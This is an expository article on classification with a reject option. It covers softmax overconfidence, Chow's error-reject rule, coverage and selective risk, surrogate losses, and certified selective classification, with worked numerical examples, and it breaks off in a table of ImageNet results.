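# Classification with a reject option, from Chow's rule to open-set recognition and visual question answering

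## What it means for a classifier to decline

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, called classes. A spam filter has two classes, and a classifier for handwritten digits has ten, 0 to 9. A learning algorithm trains the program on correctly labeled examples, adjusting it until its outputs mostly match the labels. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing.

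An ordinary classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, even when the input is poor. A classifier with a reject option may also abstain, returning no label, and then a person or a slower system can take over. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the work to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. The option matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives medical diagnosis and engineering as examples.

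### Why every input gets a label

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. For each class k the network computes a raw score z_k, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

People read p_k as the probability of class k, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest p_k. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

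Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same three probabilities as logits of 10, 9 and 8, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An input that scores badly on every class, but slightly less badly on one, can therefore get the same probabilities as an input that scores well. The probabilities must sum to 1 over the known classes, so none is left for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small leads. If one digit's logit is 3 higher than those of the other nine, which are tied, that digit gets 69% of the probability, and a lead of 5 raises this to 94%.

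In practice, a classifier can give high probabilities to inputs that belong to none of its classes, even when nobody designed those inputs to fool it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST that mislabelled only 1.69% of the test digits. Its largest class probability averaged 91% on random noise and 92% on typeface letters, but only 86% on the real digits it got wrong.

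A deliberate search can find unrecognisable images that a classifier labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, mutated images at random and kept the mutations that raised a network's output for some class. This produced static and abstract patterns that a digit network labelled with 99.99% confidence. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, found that modern classifiers also give near-certain labels to unrecognisable images. Retraining with an extra class for such images gave only partial protection.

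A network with this defect can pass its tests because they rest on the closed-set assumption. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) states this formally as the assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution, over the same K classes. The right answer is then always on the list, so a forced choice does little harm. Closed-set accuracy is the share of correct labels in such a test. For the digit network above it is 98.31%, and it would still be 98.31% if the network labelled every letter of the alphabet as a 7, since the test set has no letters in it. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) describes an alternative in which the model must also return a score for whether the input belongs to any known class.

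### Predictor, rejector, threshold

Hendrickx and colleagues split a classifier with a reject option into two parts. The predictor h assigns a label to an input x. The rejector r decides whether that label goes out. Together they form one function m, which maps inputs into the set of labels plus one extra symbol, ∅, for "no answer":

m(x) = h(x) if the rejector accepts, and m(x) = ∅ if it rejects.

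In the most common design, the rejector consists of a confidence score c(x), a number used to rank predictions by how likely they are to be right, and a threshold τ. The system answers when c(x) ≥ τ and declines otherwise. For a neural network, the easiest confidence score to obtain is its largest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability, which it already computes. With τ = 0.8, the system declines to label the three-class example above because its largest probability is 0.67. Chow's rule determines where to set τ when the penalties for errors and rejections are known.

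In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe a classifier that can decline as a pair (f, g), which they call a selective classifier. Here f is the classifier and g is a selection function, with g(x) equal to 1 for an answer and 0 for "don't know". They also point out that a confidence score only has to put predictions in the right order and need not be a true probability, which resolves some of the problems with softmax described above. For example, a score of 91% on noise does no harm if real digits score 99% and the threshold lies in between.

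### Coverage and selective risk

Once a system may stay silent, one number can't describe it. Two can. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the inputs that it answers. For N test inputs, with g_i = 1 if the system answers input i and e_i = 1 if the predictor's label for it is wrong,

coverage = (g_1 + … + g_N) / N

selective risk = (e_1·g_1 + … + e_N·g_N) / (g_1 + … + g_N)

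If the system answers nothing, the second fraction, the risk, is 0/0. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) leaves it undefined rather than setting it to zero. This is sensible, because a risk of zero would give a perfect score to a system that always declines.

Suppose a digit classifier receives ten images. The table lists them from highest to lowest confidence. In each row, the last two columns give the coverage and selective risk when the threshold equals that row's confidence, so the classifier answers for that image and all those above it.

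| Image | Confidence | Label | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| 4 | 0.95 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.84 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 0.77 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 14% |
| 8 | 0.62 | wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | 0.55 | right | 90% | 2/9 = 22% |
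| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

With no rejection, the reader is wrong 30% of the time. At a threshold of 0.77, it answers seven images and gets one wrong. Removing that last error requires a threshold above 0.95, which also rejects images 5, 6 and 7, although their labels were right. Eliminating one confident mistake can therefore reduce coverage a lot. The risk also doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises. It is 14% when the reader answers seven images and 25% when it answers four.

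Gogulapati trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it mislabelled 708 of the 10,000 test images. At one of his rejection thresholds, the network answered for 84.82% of the images and got 2.05% of those wrong. That is roughly 174 errors among the answers, which leaves about 534 among the 1,518 rejected images. The network would therefore have labelled about two thirds of the rejected images correctly.

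### Two reasons to decline

In ambiguity rejection, a classifier declines an input because several known classes fit it or because the model is unreliable in that region of the input space. For example, a digit classifier might decline a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, which even a careful person might not be able to label. Novelty rejection means declining an input because it is unlike the training data. The same classifier might decline the letter K, which fits none of its labels and never appeared in its training data.

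Ambiguity and novelty have different causes and remedies. Hendrickx and colleagues trace ambiguity to classes that overlap or to a model too simple for the true boundary between them, such as a straight line where the boundary curves. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues add wrong labels in the training data. More examples of the same sort won't help with a smudged letter, though a sharper scan might. Novelty comes from gaps in the training set, broken sensors or changes in the world since training. New data can help with novelty, since with enough labelled examples K becomes one more class. The classical theory dealt with ambiguity. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) calls the classical framework "aleatoric", which refers to uncertainty from noise in the data, because its optimal rule starts from the best possible predictor and so leaves out whatever a real model has failed to learn.

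Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, tested whether one confidence score can catch both ambiguous and unknown inputs. They added artificial ambiguous digits to MNIST, trained networks on the mixture, and then showed them pictures of clothing as the unknown input. One score was the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probability spreads over several classes. It picked out the ambiguous digits well but was arbitrary on clothing, where networks with the same training data could give the same picture a low value, a high one or anything in between. The other score was feature density, which measures how thickly the training data cluster around the input in the network's internal representation. It separated clothing from digits, but not clean digits from ambiguous ones. It also needed a network trained with special constraints. In two standard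 networks without them, the clothing fell in the same region of the representation as the digits.

A K is easier for a digit classifier to reject than some other letters. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) describes a group of digit networks that were given letters. On letters that look nothing like a digit, the networks disagreed and confidence was low. They agreed strongly on the letter I and some forms of J, because these look like a 1. An I belongs to no known class, but it resembles the training data so closely that a rejector that measures resemblance has little basis for rejecting it.

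### Where the rejector sits

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by how information flows between predictor and rejector when an input arrives.

A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor, which runs only on those that pass. One way to build it is to fit a closed surface around the training data and reject any input that falls outside it. The filter works with any predictor, including one already in use, and it saves computation when the predictor requires a lot of it. But it has no access to the predictor's output, so it can't account for where the predictor tends to fail. It therefore suits novelty rejection, which only requires comparing the input with the training data, but is poorly suited to rejecting ambiguous inputs such as a smudged 4.

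A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output to decide whether to decline an input. One example is a threshold on the maximum softmax probability. It suits ambiguity rejection, since a near tie between the digits 4 and 9 shows up directly in the class probabilities. Engineers can add it to a finished network without retraining, which probably explains much of its popularity. However, its decisions depend on the quality of the confidence score. The predictor's training also doesn't account for rejection, so part of it goes to fitting inputs that the system will later decline.

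The integrated arrangement removes that waste by making rejection one of the outputs of a single model. *SelectiveNet* (2019) presents a network that learns its predictor and selection function together. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes the extra output this requires and a training objective that includes a target coverage. It also describes Deep Gamblers, a method that adds an abstention class to the original C classes, making C + 1. The network divides its probability among the classes and abstention, as a gambler divides money between bets and a reserve. Joint training can improve both the predictor and the selection function, but it needs a purpose-built algorithm, and changing the rejection rate later may require retraining the whole model.

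The kinds of rejection an integrated model can make depend on what it learns about its inputs, and the same is true of a dependent rejector. According to the survey, a discriminative model, such as the standard neural network classifier, learns only P(Y|X), how labels depend on inputs. It doesn't estimate P(X), how common an input of this kind is, so it can support only ambiguity rejection. A model of P(X) alone supports only novelty rejection. A model of the joint distribution P(X, Y) supports both, but is very hard to learn well for images.

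### Measuring how well a score separates

The usual way to test whether that argument holds for real networks is to measure AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input the system should accept has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen input it should reject. Random scores give 50%, and scores that separate the two groups perfectly give 100%. The table of ten images has 7 right labels and 3 wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 76%. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which is convenient for comparing confidence scores, but the result doesn't show how any one threshold would perform. Other summary measures exist for that.

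How well a classifier rejects inputs depends on which inputs it is supposed to reject. Hendrycks and Gimpel report that the maximum softmax probability of their MNIST network separates right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97%. The AUROC is 90% for separating digits from random noise, and 85% for separating them from typeface letters. Gogulapati tested a distance score on the easier task of finding errors on known classes. Distance from the centre of the predicted class reached 82%, compared with 92% for the maximum softmax probability. The test used one network and one dataset and included no unknown inputs, so it doesn't show how well distance would detect them.

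The 85% and 90% figures fit poorly with the survey's strict division. A discriminative network's softmax ranked a real digit above a letter in 85 pairs out of 100, although the survey's argument implies that such a network should offer no help against novelty. The softmax carries this signal of novelty even though nothing in the training objective requires it. The signal is weaker than the one for ordinary errors, and the clothing experiment suggests that it can vary between networks.

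## Chow's rule and the trade between errors and rejections, 1957 to 2016

Chow's 1957 paper was about machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. He worked at the Burroughs Corporation, which made office machines. Agrawala (1977) reprinted the paper in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

In such a machine, a magnet magnetised the ink and a read head turned the passing character into an electrical signal. The signal ran into a delay line with a row of taps, and the voltages on the taps at one instant formed a list of numbers describing the whole character. In a simple design, each character had its own channel, which computed a weighted sum of the voltages, and the machine identified the character as the one whose channel had the highest output.

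With perfect printing and noiseless parts, this design makes no mistakes. But poor printing and electrical noise make some signals ambiguous, so an engineer might add a safeguard, such as rejecting a character whenever the second-highest output exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest. Chow pointed out that this was one of many possible designs and not necessarily the best. To find the best design, he needed a way to compare machines that make different mistakes.

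Chow took the method from statistical decision theory, which assigns a loss to every outcome and looks for the lowest expected loss. The loss can differ from one mistake to another. In his example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. He required only that a misreading have a greater loss than a rejection, and a rejection a greater loss than a correct reading. The designer also has to know how often each character occurs and how likely each character is to produce any given signal. For each signal, the best machine calculates the expected loss of naming each character and of rejecting, then chooses the option with the lowest.

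### Deriving the threshold

The rule is easiest to see with only three costs: 0 for a correct label, 1 for an error and d for a rejection. Let p_k(x) be the true probability that input x belongs to class k. The label k is wrong with probability 1 − p_k(x), so that is also its expected cost. The cheapest label is the most probable class, at a cost of 1 − p_max(x), where p_max(x) is the largest of the class probabilities. A rejection costs d whatever the input. So the rule is:

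reject x when p_max(x) < 1 − d.

At exactly 1 − d, classifying and rejecting have the same expected loss. This rule minimizes the overall expected loss because it chooses the option with the lowest expected loss for each input.

Chow's own formula allows any cost w_c for a correct reading, w_r for a rejection and w_m for a misreading, as long as they increase in that order. The machine should answer only when the probability of the top class is at least (w_m − w_r)/(w_m − w_c). If a misread cheque costs $50, a clerk's time to handle a rejected one costs $1 and a correct reading costs nothing, this threshold is 49/50, or 98%.

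The system should always answer if the rejection penalty d is above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The class probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K, and the expected penalty for choosing that class is at most 1 − 1/K. This limit is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten digits.

Some designers can't say how bad a rejection is compared with an error, but they know how many characters their clerks can read by hand, so they can fix the rejection rate instead. Chow proved that the same rule gives the fewest errors at any fixed rejection rate when the threshold is set to produce that rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, 2023) extended this to other kinds of loss and to designers who fix a target selective risk instead of a penalty for rejection.

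### An example with two overlapping classes

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that each input is a single number x. In the positive class, x follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. In the negative class, the mean is −1 and the variance is the same. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the positive class is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

and the larger of the two class probabilities is 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|)). Without a reject option, the best classifier goes by the sign of x. It mislabels a positive input when x falls below 0, one standard deviation under the mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. The negative class gives the same figure by symmetry.

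Now let the loss for a rejection be 0.1. The system should answer when the larger probability is at least 0.9, which means that exp(−2|x|) is at most 1/9 and |x| is at least ln(9)/2, or about 1.10. It therefore rejects inputs between −1.10 and 1.10. A positive input falls in this range with probability Φ(0.10) − Φ(−2.10), or about 0.52, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It falls below the range, where the system mislabels it, with probability Φ(−2.10), or 0.018.

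The system rejects 52% of inputs. Errors fall from 15.9% to 1.8% of all inputs, or 3.7% of those it answers. The expected cost falls from 0.159 to 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.521 = 0.070.

When the penalty for a rejection is 0.1 and the penalty for an error is 1, rejecting any input whose chance of error is above 10% lowers the expected penalty. This means rejecting half the inputs, even though the classifier would have mislabelled only 27% of them. The table gives the results for other rejection penalties.

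| Cost of a rejection | Rejects x between | Inputs rejected | Errors, share of all inputs | Errors, share of answers | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never rejects | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.159 |
| 0.3 | −0.42 and 0.42 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 and 0.69 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | −1.10 and 1.10 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.070 |
| 0.05 | −1.47 and 1.47 | 67.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.040 |
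| 0.01 | −2.30 and 2.30 | 90.2% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.010 |

Errors never reach zero here unless the system rejects everything, because either class can produce any value of x. Chow described an error-free machine, which rejects every signal that more than one character could have produced. It is useful only if the noise is bounded, so that some signals can come from only one character.

### Reading the error rate off the reject rate

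Chow returned to the subject in 1970 with *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Its main result is that, under the optimal rule, the error rates can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Fukunaga and Kessell restated this result in a 1972 paper that Agrawala also reprinted.

To see why, lower the cost of a rejection slightly, from d to just below d. The system now rejects a few more inputs. They all sit right at the old threshold, so each had a probability d of being an error. If the rejection rate rises by one percentage point, the error rate among all inputs therefore falls by d points. Adding up these small steps gives the error rate at any cost d:

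E(d) = −∫ t dR(t), with t running from 0 to d,

where R(t) is the share of inputs that the system rejects when a rejection costs t. (The minus sign is there because R falls as t rises.) The table agrees with this. Between d = 0.2 and d = 0.1, rejections rise by 18.7 points and errors fall by 2.7, which is about 0.15 errors avoided per rejection.

Each additional rejection therefore prevents fewer errors than the last. With two classes, the first rejections can each prevent up to half an error on average. Once the system in the example rejects half of the inputs, the next rejection prevents only about a tenth of an error.

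Counting rejections requires no labels, so an engineer can estimate the error rate from unlabelled inputs. For a system that always answers, the estimate is the average of 1 − p_max(x) over the test inputs. Fukunaga and Kessell showed that this can be more precise than labelling the same inputs and counting mistakes. Counting mistakes gives each input a score of 0 or 1, with a per-input variance of E(1 − E) for an error rate E. The per-input variance of 1 − p_max(x) is lower by at least E/K. In the two-class example, the variance is at most 0.054 instead of 0.134.

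This only works if the probabilities are right. Chow had suggested checking a model by comparing its predicted rejection rates with the observed ones, and Fukunaga and Kessell turned the idea into formal statistical tests. In simulations where they estimated the normal distributions from data, as is necessary in practice, the method underestimated the true error rate. Its accuracy depended on the number of training examples relative to the number of measurements per input.

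Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived limits on both rates for problems where the exact integrals are too hard to compute. One limit follows from the fact that each rejected input would have been misclassified with probability at least d. The error rate without rejection is therefore at least d times the rejection rate, so the rejection rate is at most the no-rejection error rate divided by d. This limit is loose. In the example, it is 53% for d = 0.3, when the true rejection rate is 20.5%, and for d = 0.1 it is above 100% and gives no information.

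Their other limit uses the equivocation, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the class after seeing the input. With two classes and no rejection, the error rate is at most half the equivocation. With rejection, the factor of one half shrinks to d/H(d), where H(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d). For d = 0.1, the factor is 0.21. The equivocation in the example is about 0.51 bits, so errors can't exceed 11% of all inputs, and they actually make up 1.8%.

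Hellman and Raviv also considered repeated measurements. If a system measures the same object n times with independent noise, its rejection rate falls exponentially as n grows. Scanning a worn numeral again can therefore help, but only if the second scan doesn't repeat the faults of the first, as it would where ink is missing from the paper.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow warned that realistic noise statistics are hard to obtain. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) found that his rule no longer gives the best trade between errors and rejections when the class probabilities are inaccurate. They proposed a separate threshold for each class.

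The two-class example shows how this can help. Suppose the training set contains 2.7 times as many positive examples as negative ones, although the classes are equally common in use. A model that fits this training set perfectly will estimate the positive probability as 1 / (1 + exp(−2x − 1)), which is too high everywhere. With a single threshold of 0.9, the system rejects inputs between −1.60 and 0.60. This threshold is too lenient for positive labels and too strict for negative ones, which raises the expected cost from 0.070 to 0.080.

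Setting a separate threshold for each label can move the rejection band back to the middle, which no single threshold can do. If the system accepts a positive label only when its estimated probability is at least 0.96, and a negative label only when its estimated probability is at least 0.77, it again rejects exactly the inputs between −1.10 and 1.10. The cost returns to 0.070, although the estimated probabilities are as wrong as before.

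Class thresholds correct this error completely because it is a constant shift in the log-odds. If a model is overconfident about some positive inputs and underconfident about others, one threshold for the whole class can't correct both. Finding the thresholds also requires labelled data from the conditions in which the system will run. Fumera and colleagues reported an advantage for class thresholds on remote-sensing images that combined several sensors, where estimation errors are hard to avoid.

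### Inputs far from every class

The probabilities in Chow's rule, like softmax outputs, sum to one over the known classes, so an unknown class gets none. In the example, an input of x = 10 lies nine standard deviations from the mean of the positive class and eleven from that of the negative class, so neither would produce it in practice. But the formula gives the positive class a probability above 99.9999%, and the system labels the input positive at any reasonable cost of rejection. The rule rejects only inputs in the middle, where the classes overlap.

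For this reason, Dubuisson and Masson (1993) added a form of novelty rejection based on distance from the known classes. In the example, their system might also reject anything below −4 or above 4. This would reject the input of 10 but only about 0.13% of the inputs from the two known classes.

Chow's machine already computed the quantity that such a test needs. Its rejection channel multiplied each character's frequency by its likelihood of producing the signal, then added up the products. The sum is the overall density of the signal, which is tiny for a signal unlike any character. But the machine compared the sum only with its individual terms. When all the terms shrink by the same factor, the comparison doesn't change, so it doesn't show how far the signal is from the known characters.

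Setting the distance threshold is harder than setting Chow's because the costs of errors and rejections aren't enough to determine it. The expected cost of accepting a strange input also depends on how often such inputs arrive and where they fall, and the training data contain none. Research on open-set recognition formally defined this risk only in the 2010s.

### Rejection as a learning problem

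A researcher can try to learn the decision to reject directly from labelled examples, instead of estimating probabilities and then applying a threshold. Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) gave early mathematical bounds for classifiers that either choose one of two classes or reject, with a fixed penalty for each rejection.

A direct approach for two classes is to learn a score f(x). The system answers "positive" when the score is well above zero, "negative" when it is well below, and rejects when it is near zero. Write the correct label as y = 1 or y = −1, and let z = y·f(x), so that z is positive when the score has the right sign. The loss on an example is then 1 for an error (z well below zero), d for a rejection (z near zero), and 0 for a correct answer (z well above zero). The goal is to find the score function with the lowest average loss on the training examples.

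Plotted against z, this cost is a step function. On the flat steps, a small change to the score doesn't change the cost, so a learning algorithm gets no information about which way to adjust the score. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard for most families of functions. The standard remedy is to minimize a surrogate loss instead, a convex function that lies above the step function. A convex function has no local minimum higher than its global minimum, so an algorithm can't get stuck in one.

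Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) built one by adding a bend to the hinge loss, a surrogate that was already common in ordinary classification. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, call their paper one of the most influential in the area. The loss is

φ(z) = 1 − z·(1 − d)/d when z is below 0,

φ(z) = 1 − z when z is between 0 and 1,

φ(z) = 0 when z is above 1.

For d = 0.1, the loss rises nine times as steeply on the wrong side of zero as on the right side, and this difference in slope makes the loss reproduce Chow's rule. For an input that is positive with probability p, the expected loss of a score s is p·φ(s) + (1 − p)·φ(−s). This function consists of straight pieces, so its lowest point is at one of the corners, where s is −1, 0 or 1. The expected losses there are p/d, 1 and (1 − p)/d. Multiplied by d, they become p, d and 1 − p, which are the expected penalties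 for answering "negative", rejecting and answering "positive". The score with the lowest expected surrogate loss therefore gives the same decision as Chow's rule, and finding it doesn't require an estimate of p.

### A rejector separate from the score

The argument above assumes that the score can take the best value at every input. A real algorithm chooses the score from a restricted family, such as linear functions, and then a threshold on the score can do badly. Cortes and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example, which is easier to follow with numbers added.

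Let x be spread evenly between 0 and 10. Below 4, labels are positive or negative with equal probability. From 4 to 7 they are all negative, and above 7 they are all positive. The predictor is h(x) = x − θ, which gives a positive label when h(x) is above zero, and a rejection again has a loss of 0.1. Without rejection, the best choice is θ = 7, which mislabels half the points below 4, for an expected loss of 0.20.

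The ideal system would keep this predictor and reject everything below 4, for an expected loss of 0.04. But a threshold on the size of h(x) first rejects the inputs closest to 7, which are all classified correctly. The coin flips are far from 7, so they count as the most confident negative predictions. With θ fixed at 7, the best threshold rejects every input, for an expected loss of 0.10. Choosing θ and the threshold together reduces the loss to 0.07 by rejecting everything below 7, which discards all the easy negatives along with the coin flips.

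Cortes and colleagues therefore learn two functions at once, a predictor h and a rejector r, each from its own family. The system rejects when r(x) is zero or less. In the example, r(x) = x − 4 is as simple as the predictor and achieves the ideal loss of 0.04.

Since the true cost is again a staircase, they needed a surrogate for the pair. For a rejection cost of c, their main one is

L = max( 1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c·(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 ).

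The first term grows when the rejector accepts an input that the predictor gets wrong, and the second grows when the rejector rejects an input. Cortes and colleagues showed that, for an input that is positive with probability p, the lowest expected loss is 3 − 2c times the smallest of p, 1 − p and c. Minimising this surrogate would therefore also give Chow's rule if both functions were unrestricted. When the functions are restricted, the method differs from Bartlett and Wegkamp's because the rejector no longer has to follow the shape of the predictor.

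With this extra freedom, a flexible rejector trained on few examples may learn to decline the particular training inputs that the predictor got wrong, which doesn't help it later. Cortes and colleagues' bound on the expected loss for new inputs includes one penalty for the richness of the predictor's family and another for that of the rejector's, where richness is roughly how well a family can fit random labels. They reported a notable experimental improvement over the best existing method based on a confidence threshold. *Boosting with Abstention*, by the same three researchers, applied the idea to boosting, which builds a strong classifier out of many weak ones, by adding a weak predictor and a weak rejector together in each round.

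It is less clear how widely the case against thresholds applies. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) makes a strong form of the claim, that rejection by confidence is in general suboptimal unless the predictor is the Bayes classifier, the best possible one. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023), which studies predicting numbers instead of classes, finds that training the predictor without regard to rejection does harm only when the family of functions is not rich enough. In the coin-flip example, a family that included curves could learn a score close to zero below 4, and an ordinary threshold would then work.

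Franc and colleagues proved that for any fixed classifier, even a poor one, the best way to reject is to put a threshold on that classifier's true probability of error at each input. In the example, this probability is 0.5 below 4 and zero elsewhere, so a threshold on it finds the ideal rejection region while θ stays at 7. Rejection failed there because it used distance from θ to measure confidence. A separate function can provide a better measure without changing the classifier. One method that Franc and colleagues propose trains such a function on labelled examples to predict the classifier's loss.

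## Selective classification and its guarantees, 2010 to 2026

Chow's rule needs a cost for rejection, and in many applications nobody can name one. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control to the driver. It is hard to say how many unnecessary handovers are worth one avoided mistake. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked instead how much coverage a learning algorithm can reach at a given risk.

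A designer can fix the coverage, the risk or the penalty for a rejection. Each choice selects a point on the same curve of risk against coverage, so El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the whole curve. They also dropped Chow's assumption that the designer knows the probabilities. Their algorithm has only labelled examples, and they looked for guarantees that hold for any distribution the examples come from.

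### Answering only where all candidates agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener started with the noise-free case. A learning algorithm chooses from a set of candidate classifiers, called hypotheses, and in this case one unknown hypothesis in the set labels every input correctly. The hypotheses that label all the training examples correctly form the version space, so it always contains the correct hypothesis.

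Their system answers an input only if every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 10 and each hypothesis labels inputs negative below a cut-off θ and positive above it. The training set has negative examples at 1, 3 and 4 and positive examples at 6 and 9. Any θ between 4 and 6 fits these examples. These hypotheses all label 2 negative and 8 positive, but some label 5 negative and others label it positive. The system therefore answers for inputs below 4 and above 6 and declines in between.

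The system's answers are certain to be correct, because the correct hypothesis is one of those that agreed. No other system with the same certainty can answer more inputs. For example, the training data fit both θ = 4.5 and θ = 5.5, so a system that labelled 5 positive would be wrong if θ were 5.5, and one that labelled it negative would be wrong if θ were 4.5.

Coverage is then the only thing left to worry about, since a system that declines everything is never wrong either. More training examples help. With 99 examples at random positions, the gap around the true cut-off takes up about 2% of the range on average. For a finite set of |F| hypotheses and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

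coverage ≥ 1 − (|F|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof considers any group of hypotheses that all agree on a fraction less than 1 − ε of the inputs. Every hypothesis in the group can fit the training data only if all m examples fall where the group agrees, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|F| such groups, so the probability that all the hypotheses in any one of them fit the data is at most 2^|F|·(1 − ε)^m. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

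With 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, the formula guarantees a coverage of 24% after 100 examples, 92% after 1,000 and 99.2% after 10,000. The corresponding result for a learner that always answers contains ln|F| in place of |F|, here 4.6 instead of 100. Certainty therefore requires many more examples when there are many hypotheses, and El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the formula cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

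With infinitely many hypotheses, the guaranteed coverage can be zero. In one example, the classifiers are straight lines in a plane, and the positive and negative inputs lie on two separate arcs that bulge towards each other. For any new point on an arc, some line separates that point from its neighbours and still fits all the training data. The classifiers in the version space therefore disagree about almost every new input, however large the training set. This is a worst case, and linear classifiers do have a coverage guarantee when the inputs come from a finite mixture of normal distributions.

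The system can use the version space without listing every classifier in it. For linear classifiers, it can add the new input to the training set with a positive label and check whether a line still separates the classes, then do the same with a negative label. If a line separates them in both cases, the system declines to classify the input.

The argument can fail when training labels are noisy, because one wrong label can remove the best hypothesis from the version space, and the rest may then agree on a wrong answer. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) sets a weaker goal for this case, which is to perform as well as the best hypothesis in the set wherever the system answers, though that hypothesis may itself make errors. The method also requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, which is computationally hard, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated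 it in practice. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) returns to the idea with a "Lipschitz-consistent" version space, where a Lipschitz condition limits how fast a function's output can change with its input.

### Certifying a threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method uses a trained neural network, any confidence score and a set of labelled examples, and doesn't need a version space. The user sets a target risk r* and a small probability δ, and the method searches for a confidence threshold that keeps the true selective risk below r* with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the labelled examples.

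The calculation is simplest when the designer fixes one threshold in advance. Suppose the system accepts n labelled examples and gets all of them right. If its true risk were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99^n, which first falls below 0.001 at n = 688. Certifying a risk of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence therefore requires 688 accepted examples if there are no errors, or 920 if there is one. With 300 accepted examples and no errors, the designer can certify only that the risk is at most 2.3%, at the same confidence.

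For e errors among n accepted examples, the certified risk is the value b that solves

Σ C(n, j)·b^j·(1 − b)^(n−j) = δ, with j running from 0 to e.

The left side, a binomial tail, is the probability of e or fewer errors if the true risk were b. For larger values of b, this probability is below δ.

In practice the designer has to search for the threshold, and the method does this in five steps:

1. Sort the m labelled examples by confidence.
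2. Put the threshold at the middle example and count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
3. Compute the certified risk b from these counts.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat on the remaining half of the range, for log₂ m rounds, rounded up.

Each round is another chance for a bad threshold to look good by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of rounds. With 25,000 labelled examples there are 15 rounds. Certifying a 1% error rate then takes 957 accepted examples, all classified correctly, compared with 688 without the correction. The halving search still needs far fewer examples than testing all 25,000 possible thresholds with the same kind of correction, which would take 1,695.

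The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a useless one, because the proof requires no assumption about the order of the examples. A poor score reduces coverage, and it may leave no threshold that meets the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with δ = 0.001. They used about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and about 25,000 others to test it. The table gives the coverage on the test images for two networks, VGG-16 and the more accurate ResNet-50. A prediction counts as correct in the top-1 task if the network's highest-scoring class is the right one, and in the top-5 task if the right class is among its five highest-scoring.

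| Task | Target risk | Coverage, VGG-16 | Coverage, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 2% | 23.2% | 25.9% |
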